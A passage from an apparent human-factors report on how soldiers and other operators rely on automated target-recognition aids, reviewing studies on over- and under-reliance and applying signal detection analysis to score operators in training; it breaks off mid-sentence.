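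The two-step protocol takes longer because the operator has to finish one judgment before starting another, and the extra seconds change the tactical problem when the enemy can fire back. The protocol also removes much of the purpose of a targeting aid. An aid that draws a box around a shape behind a hedge helps the gunner find it, but a gunner who has to decide first must search without that help. Among the 22 studies, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) examined time pressure, but with drug prescriptions and logic puzzles, so how much the protocol would hinder someone searching a thermal image remains a matter of judgment.

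Deciding first may also change the behavior that the instructor wants to measure. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), an Army Research Laboratory report, describes two sets of experiments that suggest this. Students saw photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, each for about three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. About half of the photographs contained one. The students had an aid that they believed scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a person. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

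In one experiment, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. According to the abstract of the journal article, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed 226 slides, either with no aid or with one that was correct about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong (which the researchers called misuse) and 0.13 when it was right (disuse). This gap appeared regardless of the aid's reliability.

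In the other studies the students recorded their own answer before they saw the aid's. After 200 slides some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether the aid's decisions or their own would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the aid was far better, 81 percent chose their own. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of these studies explained that they trusted themselves more.

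Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people misuse an aid when its advice comes first and disuse it when they decide first. The order probably matters, but the two measures differ, which weakens the comparison. One is the error rate on individual slides, and the other is a single choice at the end about whether the student's own record or the aid's would determine their pay. A student could weigh the aid's advice sensibly on each slide and still prefer to be paid for their own work.

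Misuse exceeded disuse as a rate, but disuse can still cause more errors when the aid is usually right. Both rates come from the students' confidence ratings, by a method from signal detection analysis, so they are not simple shares of advice accepted or rejected. Treating them as simple shares gives a rough idea of scale. With the 90 percent aid, the students would have made about 6 errors on the 23 slides where the aid was wrong and about 26 on the 203 where it was right, so rejecting right advice would have been the larger problem. Accepting all of the aid's advice would have produced 23 errors. With the 60 percent aid, they would have made about 24 errors by accepting wrong advice and 18 by rejecting right advice. An instructor deciding what to train therefore needs the counts as well as the rates.

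As a compromise, the instructor could use the two-step protocol in a short, slow block of contacts to show what the operator can do alone and when they switch to the aid's advice. The instructor could then run the realistic scenario with the advice on screen from the start and score it with the accept/reject table.

### Alerts and silence

So far the aid has labeled every contact, but many aids mark only the objects they classify as targets, so the operator must also interpret unmarked stretches of image. Meyer (2001, 2004) distinguished the operator's response to an alert (compliance) from the response to its absence (reliance on silence), and linked each to a different kind of error by the aid. False alarms should make operators slower to act on alerts or lead them to ignore alerts altogether (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses should make operators keep checking the raw data when the aid is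 silent, which takes them away from their other tasks.

If compliance and reliance on silence are independent, false alarms should not affect reliance on silence, and misses should not affect compliance. An operator who understands the aid would behave this way. For example, operators can fully trust the silence of an aid that never misses a target, however many false alarms it gives.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a University of Illinois report on work for an Army contract (journal version 2007). The students used a joystick to keep a drifting object on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred on half of the trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures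 in the 80 scored trials but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both flawed aids were therefore right 60 percent of the time. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and a green or red screen after each trial showed whether their response had been correct.

The table gives the share of trials on which students agreed with the aid.

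| | True alert | Correct silence | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 96% | 93% | n/a | n/a |
| Aid with false alarms | 93% | 92% | 35% | n/a |
| Aid with misses | 100% | 82% | n/a | 5% |

The aid's misses affected students as Meyer's account predicts. Students whose aid missed some failures complied with every true alert, and did so as fast as students with the perfect aid, but they accepted its silence less often when there was no failure. They also caught nearly all the failures it missed, so they must have been watching the gauge themselves.

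False alarms impaired both compliance and reliance. Compliance with true alerts fell only to 93 percent, but the students took 1.69 seconds to respond to these alerts, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds with no aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students double-checked the gauge before agreeing. An instructor who logs only the decision would miss most of this change. The same students also steered worse than those with the perfect aid before any alert had sounded and on trials without alerts, although their aid was always correct when silent.

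Dixon and colleagues take the steering result as evidence that compliance and reliance on silence are not entirely independent. They suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may come to see the whole aid as error-prone. They also consider whether the students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, but doubt this because responses to alerts were slower. It remains a real possibility, though. The aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a few seconds of silence at the beginning of a trial did not yet mean that all was well. The evidence also comes from about eight students per group and an aid much worse than any an army would knowingly issue. Dixon and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a single process behind both responses.

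This distinction means that a gunner's session needs four kinds of contact: targets with a box, targets without one, harmless objects with a box, and harmless objects or empty terrain without one. The accept/reject table then splits in two, one for boxes and one for unmarked terrain. Reliance on the absence of a box is harder to observe, because a gunner who correctly ignores an empty hedgerow does nothing that the log can record. The instructor can count how many of the targets missed by the aid the gunner finds, and how often the gunner zooms in on unmarked ground. Performance on a second task, as in the Illinois experiment, is another indirect measure.

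### False boxes and missing boxes in a target search

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) tested both kinds of error in a task closer to the gunner's. In the study, 140 people (83 undergraduates and 57 online workers) searched computer-generated grassland for tanks and clicked on each one, with no time limit. An aid placed an icon above each object it identified as a tank. Its only errors were missed tanks for one group and icons above houses for the other. Each person worked with the aid at six reliability levels between 25 and 100 percent and also searched without any icons.

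False icons did far more harm than missing icons. People in the false-icon group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those in the missing-icon group, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Even a small share of false icons made them miss more tanks than they did with no aid, though every real tank carried an icon. People in the missing-icon group never found fewer tanks than they did unaided. False icons did more harm at longer distances, probably because an icon over a far-off object is harder to check.

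Search times suggest a reason. People searched each scene for longer as their aid missed more tanks, while the group whose aid marked more houses searched for less time and reported less mental drain. Monfort and colleagues think this second group gave up. These people also accepted more false icons as the aid got worse, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect and of what Dixon and colleagues found. (Monfort and colleagues use "reliance" for accepting valid icons and "compliance" for accepting invalid ones, which differs from Meyer's usage.) The participants were students earning course credit and online workers paid $3, who may give up sooner than soldiers would, though soldiers also tire.

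Some of the difference in missed tanks may come from the design. Each reliability level had 36 marked or markable objects, and in the false-icon group the houses replaced some of the tanks. At 25 percent reliability, that group had 9 real tanks to find, while the missing-icon group had 36. When real targets are scarce, people tend to miss more of them for that reason alone.

The two groups reported about the same trust in the aid. Monfort and colleagues conclude that people were partly unaware of how much false icons harmed their performance. Equal trust was not unreasonable, since both aids made the same share of errors at each level. But an instructor could not have learned from a trust questionnaire that one group was far more likely to miss a tank. Earlier findings differ. Monfort and colleagues cite two studies that found similar harm from false alarms and misses, and one in which people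 put more trust in the aid that gave false alarms. Which error does more harm probably depends on the task, so results from a gauge or a grassland scene cannot replace a test on the aid and images that the operators will use.

### Approval without an answer key

None of these participants took part as soldiers. A far larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 members of the Israeli military in two experiments with a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. Its abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprinted in August, reports strong "algorithmic aversion" (the reverse of the automation bias that many people fear), especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

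It is unclear whether the study measured under-reliance in the sense used here. The abstract gives no rates for accepting right and wrong recommendations. A commenter on the Schneier post says the experiments compared AI with human analysts, and mentions strike approval and certainty as the outcomes. If that is accurate, the study measured whether participants accepted advice but not whether they were right to accept it. A lower approval rate for the AI's recommendations would show that the source mattered to participants, but not which approval rate was better, because turning down a recommendation is under-reliance only if the recommendation was sound.

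People may also behave differently in a scenario than in a campaign. Another commenter quotes the paper on reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A simulator version of the experiment could show whether approvals were correct by giving each strike scenario a known answer, making some recommendations wrong, and counting approvals of right and wrong recommendations separately for the AI and the human analyst.

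## Signal detection analysis of operator and aid

The accept/reject table shows how often an operator makes errors but not why. A gunner who accepts the "hostile" label on a farm tractor may be unable to tell a tractor from an armored vehicle in a thermal image. Another gunner may notice that the shape is odd but be willing to call almost anything a target. The first needs practice at recognizing vehicles, and the second needs a stricter threshold. Signal detection analysis separates these two causes. It also estimates the best result a particular operator could reach with a particular aid, and without that estimate it is hard to say whether an over-reliance rate is too high.

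### Hits, false alarms, d' and the criterion

The analysis starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets that the observer calls targets. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-targets that the observer calls targets.

Signal detection theory assumes that each contact gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a target, expressed as a single number that combines shape, heat, movement and so on. This amount follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for targets and another for non-targets. Targets give more evidence on average, but the two curves overlap. The observer chooses how much evidence to require before saying "target", and this amount is called the response criterion.

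Two formulas recover the observer's eyesight and criterion from the rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. Thus z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves. An observer with a d' of 0 is guessing, and one with a d' of 5 is almost never wrong. The criterion, c, is 0 for a neutral observer, negative for one who readily calls "target", and positive for a cautious one.

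The formulas for d' and c follow from the two curves. If the midpoint between the averages is 0, targets average d'/2 and non-targets average −d'/2. The share of targets above the criterion, H, then satisfies z(H) = d'/2 − c, and the share of non-targets above it, F, satisfies z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d', and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

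Here are three invented gunners who each judge 50 targets and 50 non-targets without an aid.

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager gunner | 45 | 17 | 78% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Neutral gunner | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Cautious gunner | 33 | 5 | 78% | 1.69 | +0.43 |

All three gunners distinguish targets from non-targets equally well. The eager gunner engages 17 non-targets and the cautious one engages 5 only because they use different thresholds for engaging. A course that moved the eager gunner to the cautious one's threshold would not have improved vehicle recognition, but it might still be worth running if engaging a non-target is a worse mistake than missing a target.

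The same formulas apply to the aid. If it labels 90 percent of targets and 10 percent of non-targets "hostile", its d' is 2.56 and its c is 0. The instructor can therefore compare the gunner, the aid, and the two working together on one scale.

### A separate criterion for each label

The contingent criterion model, proposed by Robinson and Sorkin in 1985, is the usual account of how people use an aid with two labels. The aid labels the contact first. The operator then looks at the image and applies one criterion if the label is "hostile" and a stricter one if the label is "not hostile". The label changes only the operator's criterion, so d' stays the same.

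How far it should move depends on how likely each label is to be right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, gives this from the target prevalence, p, and the aid's H and F:

P(target, given "hostile") = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

P(target, given "not hostile") = p(1 − H) / (p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

If half the contacts are targets, the aid described above gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent, after "hostile" and 10 percent after "not hostile". (With one target in fifty, the first figure drops to about 16 percent, as on the patrol described earlier.)

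The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence in the image. It is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the contact were a target than if it were not. Multiplying the odds of a target given the label by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after looking. Calling "target" is the better choice when those odds are above even, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed (1 − P) / P, where P is the probability of a target given the label. After "hostile" this threshold is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so the gunner should call a target unless the evidence in the image is more than nine times as probable for a non-target as for a target. After "not hostile" the threshold is 9.

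If the two errors are not equally bad, the threshold is multiplied by the ratio of the harm from engaging a non-target to the harm from missing a target. If engaging a non-target is four times as bad, the thresholds become 4/9 and 36.

With two normal curves of equal variance, the likelihood ratio at evidence x is e^(d'x), so the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the threshold divided by the operator's d'. For a gunner with a d' of 1.5, the best criteria are −1.46 after "hostile" and +1.46 after "not hostile" when the errors are equally bad. When engaging a non-target is four times as bad, they are −0.54 and +2.39.

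The distance between the two criteria is 2.93 in both cases. Changes in target prevalence or in the relative seriousness of misses and false alarms shift both criteria by the same amount in the same direction, so the gap depends only on how informative the aid's labels are and how well the operator sees. It therefore makes sense to use the gap to measure reliance and the midpoint to measure general caution. For example, rules of engagement can make a gunner stricter without making the gunner rely less on the aid.

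At a criterion of −1.46, the gunner accepts 99 percent of the aid's correct "hostile" labels and 76 percent of its wrong ones. Despite the 76 percent over-reliance rate, this is the best policy for this gunner with this aid and equal costs, because a stricter criterion would reject more additional correct labels than wrong ones. With the fourfold cost, the best policy accepts 90 percent of the correct "hostile" labels and 42 percent of the wrong ones. A fixed pass mark for the over-reliance rate makes little sense unless the instructor also knows the operator's unaided d', the aid's d' and the costs.

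### How good the pair could be

Researchers compare an aided operator's performance with that of several rules for combining the operator's judgment with the aid's. The table shows how these rules perform for the gunner with a d' of 1.5 and the aid with a d' of 2.56, assuming that half the contacts are targets and that misses and false alarms are weighted equally.

| Rule | Team d' | Correct |
|---|---|---|
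| Gunner alone | 1.50 | 77% |
| Coin flip | 1.96 | 84% |
| Probability matching | 2.42 | 89% |
| The better one decides | 2.56 | 90% |
| Best contingent criterion | 2.70 | 91% |
| Equal weighting | 2.87 | 92% |
| Optimal weighting | 2.97 | 93% |

Under the coin-flip rule, the gunner settles every disagreement with the aid at random. The team's hit rate is then the average of the gunner's and the aid's hit rates, (0.90 + 0.773) / 2 = 0.837, and its false alarm rate is 0.163.

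A gunner who matches probabilities follows the aid as often as the aid is right, which here is 90% of the time, and uses their own judgment otherwise. The hit rate is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.773 = 0.887, and the false alarm rate is 0.113.

Under the next rule the gunner simply accepts every label, because the aid is the better of the two.

With the best contingent criterion, the gunner's hit rate is 0.987 when the aid labels a target "hostile" and 0.237 when it labels a target "not hostile". The aid labels 90 percent of targets "hostile", so the team's hit rate is 0.9 × 0.987 + 0.1 × 0.237 = 0.912. The same calculation for non-targets gives a false alarm rate of 0.088.

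The last two rules need an aid that displays the strength of its evidence as well as a label. The operator averages that evidence with their own. If the operator weights each source ideally, the team's d' is the square root of 1.5² + 2.56², which is 2.97. If they weight both equally, the team's d' is the sum of the two d' values divided by the square root of 2.

An instructor should not rank operators by d' alone. A gunner who calls a target whenever either the gunner or the aid detects one reaches a d' of 2.51, far above the coin-flip rule's, but is right on 84 percent of contacts, the same as with the coin flip. Calling a target on either detection biases the team so strongly toward calling targets (c = −0.74) that it adds as many false alarms as hits.

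The gap between accepting every label and using the labels perfectly is about one percentage point. This gunner is much worse than the aid at recognizing vehicles, so even ideal training in reliance can add very little. If the gunner were as good as the aid, the best contingent criterion would bring the team to 95 percent correct, and the gunner would accept only a third of the wrong labels. For an operator much weaker than the aid, practice at recognizing vehicles may improve the safeguard more than any amount of instruction about trust.

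### What people achieve

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real people with these rules. (The copy of the manuscript in the Flinders University archive misprints several of the formulas, including the squares in the optimal-weighting rule, so it is safer to derive them than to copy them.)

Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the true split was 52 to 48. The cover story was that they were sorting samples of a fictional mineral. An aid with a d' of 3 gave its judgment before each image appeared, and participants were told that it was right 93 percent of the time. After some practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every image whether they had been right.

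The first experiment had 40 people and an aid that gave its judgment along with a number for the strength of its evidence. The second had 37 people and an aid that gave only its judgment. The third repeated the first with 36 people and added a running score, which rose five points for each correct answer and fell five for each error.

The aid raised d' by 0.54 on average over the three experiments, but participants still did worse than they would have done by copying the aid on every image. In the first experiment, for instance, they had a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, so they were right on about 90 percent of images. Across all three experiments, the optimal-weighting rule predicted a d' 1.00 higher than observed, the best contingent criterion 0.69 higher, "the better one decides" 0.29 higher, and probability matching, which came closest, 0.11 higher. The coin flip was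 the only rule that participants beat, by 0.27. The strength numbers made no detectable difference.

Participants' criteria moved toward the aid's judgment, but only about half as far as they should have. The estimated criteria were −0.54 after a "yes" from the aid and +0.60 after a "no", and the optimal values were −1.19 and +1.19. This shortfall alone can produce a result that looks like probability matching. If the gunner in the worked example moves the criterion to −0.73 and +0.73, half the ideal distance, the team's d' is 2.44, compared with 2.42 for probability matching. The gunner is right on about 89 percent of contacts, slightly fewer than if they accepted every label.

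Bartlett and McCarley could not settle whether people were moving their criterion too little, because a second account, in which each person defers to the aid in some fixed share of disagreements, fitted the data just as well. The difference matters for training because an operator who moves a criterion too little still overrides the aid mainly when the image is clear, which is when overriding makes sense, while one who defers at a fixed rate overrides regardless of what the image shows. They lean toward the criterion account, partly because the other account needed deference rates spread evenly from never to always, with no typical behavior. That seems a fairly weak reason, since people in these experiments could well have differed that much. A simulator session could test the two accounts directly by checking whether a gunner's overrides cluster on contacts that the same gunner identifies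 easily without the aid.

The shortfall also appears in tasks that don't use colored dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with a 93 percent reliable aid. Three experiments varied when the aid's judgment appeared, how certain people could be about the target, and how common targets were. In all three, performance was closest to the coin-flip rule's prediction and lower than with the dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed five experiments in which people decided whether two faces matched with the help of a face recognition system. Participants consistently did worse than the system alone, and the least efficient rules again fitted best.

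In the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) tried to make the aid's output easier to read by presenting its evidence as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or descriptions that combined words with position. Aided performance remained highly inefficient in every format.

People can use a poor aid more efficiently than a good one. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable. The two better aids improved people's judgments and the 60 percent aid did not, but people came close to the best possible performance only with the 60 percent aid. This is because the best strategy with an aid that poor is to mostly ignore it, and people underuse aids anyway. An operator who scores near the benchmark with a weak training aid may therefore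 fall well short of it with the good one that the unit fields. It would be a mistake to carry over an efficiency score from a training aid much worse than the real one.

All of these studies find that people use a good aid too little, yet this is compatible with the common worry about automation bias. In the worked example, an operator whose criterion moves half as far as it should will still accept roughly half of the aid's wrong labels, and anyone who looks only at those cases will see over-reliance.

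### Reliance on a combat identification aid

Most of these tasks had little to do with weapons. In a 2009 experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands applied the same approach to a soldier's rifle sight. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a Defence R&D Canada report, summarizes the experiment as part of a larger project on avoiding friendly fire.

The simulated aid has two parts. A unit on the soldier's weapon sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The aid can confirm friends but cannot identify enemies. If no reply comes, it reports "unknown", and the person in the sights may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

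An invented example shows how weak the evidence from an "unknown" response can be. Suppose a patrol meets 40 enemies, 20 civilians and 40 friendly soldiers, 4 of whom have dead transponders. The aid reports "unknown" for 64 people, of whom 40, or about 63 percent, are enemies. If shooting a friend or a civilian were as bad as letting an enemy go, a soldier could fire on slightly less visual evidence than usual, with a likelihood ratio above 0.6. If it were four times as bad, the ratio would have to be above 2.4, so the soldier should still want positive evidence from the image.

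Wang and colleagues had 24 participants decide whether to shoot simulated soldiers with the help of an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told some participants what it was. To measure reliance, they calculated the best response bias for each condition from the share of targets and the payoffs, then compared it with each participant's actual bias. A difference in one direction means over-reliance, and a difference in the other means under-reliance. This is better than counting how often participants agree with the aid, because it compares their reliance with a correct level that changes with the aid.

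Participants who knew the aid's true reliability trusted it and relied on it more appropriately. Those who did not know the reliability had difficulty estimating it. Trust was correlated with participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability, and reliance was correlated with trust, but belief and reliance were not strongly related. Bryant takes this to suggest that trust links belief to reliance.

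That reading is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. If belief affected reliance only through trust, and both links were moderate, belief and reliance would be only weakly correlated, which would be easy to miss with 24 people. The link between trust and reliance also conflicts with the result from the Army aviators, though both samples are small.

Two further experiments in the project concerned the display. Changing how the aid was activated and what form its feedback took affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance. A display that faded as the aid's reliability fell improved participants' sensitivity, and combining the reliability information with the identification led to more appropriate reliance than showing it separately.

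Knowing about an aid's weakness does not always help. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, gave 24 people a display of friendly positions that lagged behind events. False alarms (shots at friends) increased, while hits did not fall significantly. Participants were biased toward engaging whether or not they knew about the delay. The rifle sight may differ because its users can turn a reliability figure fairly directly into a threshold, whereas someone who knows a map is late still has to work out where everybody is now.

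### Changing the aid's criterion

An aid also has a criterion, which its designers choose. Navies often set mine-detection software to mark anything doubtful, because a missed mine can sink a ship. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, examined how operators respond when that setting changes. The experiment comes from Knocton's master's-level work, *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* (2020).

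Seventy people from a university looked for mines in sonar images of the sea floor. The researchers had inserted a mine into half of the images. The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83 of 100 images in both of its settings, with a d' of about 2.

| | Cautious setting | Eager setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Empty images marked | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
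| Marked images that had a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that had a mine | 20% | 12% |

The bottom two rows can be calculated from the counts above them. An operator who understood the change would want somewhat more visual evidence before accepting a rectangle from the eager aid and would worry less about unmarked images.

One group of participants received the aid's false alarm rate before each aided block and the other did not. The uninformed group called "mine" more readily when the aid was set to flag mines more readily, while the informed group's response bias stayed about the same. The informed group also trusted the aid more overall (p = .040), but neither group's trust differed between the two settings.

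Knocton and colleagues see the steady bias as a benefit of informing people, since mines were equally common throughout. That is reasonable, but they calculated the bias over all the images in a block, so the result cannot show whether informed participants treated rectangles and unmarked images differently, as calibrated reliance would require. The article gives the formula for c, where 0 is neutral, but reports values from 1.01 to 1.12. A c that high, with about 81 percent of answers correct, would require a d' of nearly 3, well above the aid's. The values may be likelihood ratios, for which 1 is neutral. On either measure, a lower value means participants were more ready to call "mine", so the direction of the effect is the same.

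The script also overstated how often the eager aid gave false alarms. It told participants to expect them on 24 percent of trials, but they occurred on 24 percent of the images without a mine, or 12 percent of all trials. Instructors should probably give the share of rectangles that are right, as Knocton and colleagues suggest for future studies, because that is the figure an operator looking at a rectangle needs.

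The aid did not improve detection. People were right on 70 percent of images in their first block without the aid and 84 percent in their second, compared with 81 and 82 percent with it. Sensitivity with the eager aid was significantly lower than in the second unaided block. Comparing aided performance with only the first unaided block would have made a gain from practice look like a benefit of the aid.

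Bartlett's thesis also includes a baggage-screening experiment on the aid's criterion. The experiment found no sign that false alarms from a 95 percent reliable aid did more harm than misses, whereas false icons were far more damaging in the tank search by Monfort and colleagues.

### Soldiers with a live threat estimate

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested an aid whose output changes while the operator watches. They put 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and analyzed data from 29, excluding those who felt unwell, performed very poorly, were drowsy or had incomplete data. A figure in uniform walked toward the soldier along a city street, starting 50 or 75 meters away. Its camouflage blended a friendly and an enemy pattern, and the soldier had to decide which side the figure was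 on while also watching windows for civilians.

In one condition the aid only drew a box around the figure. In the other two it also showed an estimate of the threat, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots, updated ten times a second. The estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

The threat estimates made little difference to soldiers' overall error rate, but they seemed to change which mistakes soldiers made. With unblended camouflage and a box alone, soldiers were reluctant to call "enemy". For figures that started far away, about 18 percent of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38 percent of their "friendly" calls. That difference disappeared with the threat estimates. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the aid more when the target was hard to see, and so departed from the cautious habit they had learned in training.

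That is sensible if the aid is more accurate than the soldier at that range. But the difference disappeared because the "enemy" calls got worse. About 33 percent of them were wrong with the dots and 39 percent with the bar, while the "friendly" calls hardly improved. In signal detection terms, the soldiers seem to have adopted a more lenient criterion without gaining sensitivity. On a real street, a larger share of the people they engaged would be friends. The intervals around these estimates are wide, and at least one looks misprinted, so the size of the change is uncertain.

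The study did not measure trust directly or calculate d' and c, and it does not report how often the threat estimate was right at each distance. Without those accuracy rates, readers cannot work out the best criterion or tell whether the soldiers moved theirs too far or not far enough. A training simulator that shows a changing estimate should log the estimate's value at the moment the soldier decides.

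### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas for d' and c assume that the evidence from targets varies as much as the evidence from non-targets. Targets may well vary more, since some vehicles stand in the open and others behind hedges. Suppose that one unit of evidence is the standard deviation for non-targets, and that targets average 2 units more than non-targets, with a standard deviation of 1.5 units. An observer whose criterion is 1 unit above the non-target average gets a calculated d' of 1.67. Raising the criterion to 2 units gives 2.0 and lowering it to 0 gives 1.33, although the observer's ability to tell targets from non-targets has not changed. This is a serious problem for any analysis of aided decisions, because the aid is meant to move the criterion. One remedy is to have operators rate their confidence on each contact, which gives several points on the ROC curve instead of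 one and lets the analyst estimate both standard deviations.

The benchmarks also assume that the operator's errors and the aid's errors are independent once the true identity of the contact is known. Bartlett and McCarley could guarantee this because their computer drew the aid's evidence at random and the aid never examined the dots. A gunner and an aid that use the same thermal image are likely to be misled by the same smoke, clutter and partly hidden shapes. If their evidence correlates at 0.5 among contacts of the same kind, the best possible d' for the pair in the worked example drops from 2.97 to about 2.58, barely above the aid's own 2.56. An instructor who used the higher benchmark would conclude that the gunner had used the aid poorly, when combining the two could have gained almost nothing. A second sensor or a crew in another position provides more independent evidence, which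 is a reason to teach gunners to verify with a different source rather than just look longer at the same image.

Researchers can estimate the correlation in a simulator by recording the operator's unaided judgments on the images the aid classifies and checking whether the operator and the aid make errors on the same ones. The two-step procedure already collects these data.

Finally, d' is unstable when there are few targets. An observer who finds 5 of 5 targets has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Analysts usually add half a case to each count, as Bartlett and McCarley did, which turns 5 of 5 into 5.5 of 6 and 4 of 5 into 4.5 of 6. Even then, a single extra detection raises d' by about 0.7, more than the aid did in those three experiments. The operator's criterion after each label is even harder to estimate. In 100 contacts, half of them targets, a 93 percent reliable aid wrongly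 labels only three or four non-targets as targets, and the estimate of the criterion after a "target" label depends heavily on how the operator responded to those few. Bartlett and McCarley dealt with this by fitting more than 100 people at once. An instructor grading one gunner can't do that, and has to either use many more contacts or accept a much less precise grade.

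## Detecting the aid's errors after practice with a failing aid

Wickens's advice to expose trainees to a failure before service is useful only if a gunner who has seen the aid fail in practice is more likely to notice the next failure. Several experiments have tested this, most of them with students running a simulated spacecraft. Practice helped people catch the kind of failure they had practiced with, but did little to help them catch other kinds.

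### What to record when the aid fails

The simplest measures are counts of omission and commission errors. Omission errors must be defined with a deadline, because nearly everyone notices an unmarked enemy vehicle once it opens fire.

Detection time runs from the moment the target becomes visible in the image to the moment the gunner reports it. Gunners who never notice the target have no detection time, and an average that leaves them out is misleading. If half of one class notices an unmarked vehicle after 8 seconds and the other half never does, that class has a better average than one in which everyone notices it after 12 seconds. Instructors should report the share of gunners who noticed the target before the deadline, along with a median that counts those who never noticed it as the slowest.

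Neither measure shows why a gunner missed the error, but the verification score helps explain it. The score is the share of the relevant information that the operator inspected before acting on the aid's output. If identifying the warm shape takes both the zoom and the daylight camera, a gunner who uses only the zoom scores 0.5.

The simulator can log when a gunner zooms or changes camera, but the instructor has to track the gunner's gaze to detect a longer look at an image already on the screen. Gaze tracking can also be used in flight. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, recorded eye gaze and head position while pilots worked through live aerial combat maneuvers with simulated autonomy in control. Pilots who also had a system for directing their attention performed better, trusted the autonomy more and reported less workload. Their higher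 trust doesn't show that they would catch more of the autonomy's errors, so the errors they catch have to be counted separately.

### How much checking is enough

Measuring verification by clicks can lead to a different conclusion than measuring it by time. In one task in *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, the 33 people whom the researchers had told about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the information, compared with 234 seconds for the 28 people in the control group. But the informed group clicked more often on that level (33 clicks to 28) and in the details beneath it (22 to 12). Individuals varied a lot, and neither measure shows whether people looked at the information that would have revealed an error.

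Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a better method in AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. When something breaks, such as a valve sticking, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests what to do. The operator then sends a repair order, and a wrong order leaves the fault in place. To check the diagnosis, the operator can open tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes. Each appears only after a click and vanishes after ten seconds, so the computer records every check. Two smaller tasks, including writing down a reading every minute, keep the operator busy.

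Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, scored these checks in two ways. One score covered every reading that could help to check a diagnosis, and the other covered only the readings needed to be sure of it, usually two to four per fault. In the first of two experiments, 42 engineering students worked with some version of the aid. Over three 40-minute blocks, they opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while still opening about 93.5 percent of the necessary ones.

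The students diagnosed almost all of the faults correctly in those blocks, and they seem to have learned which readings they needed for a diagnosis. An instructor who counted every click would still have concluded that they were becoming careless. Manzey and colleagues take their benchmark from Moray and Inagaki, who call an operator "eutactic" if they sample information as often as the situation requires. By this standard, an operator is complacent only if they check less often than that.

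The students' checks were less complete when the checks were harder. They opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings when two were enough, 93.1 percent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 percent when they also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repairs itself were the most likely to skip the interventions.

For a gunner, the necessary amount of checking also depends on what the delay costs. Let q be the probability that a label is wrong, s the chance that a check reveals the error, L the harm of acting on a wrong label, and C the expected harm of the delay. Checking is worthwhile when

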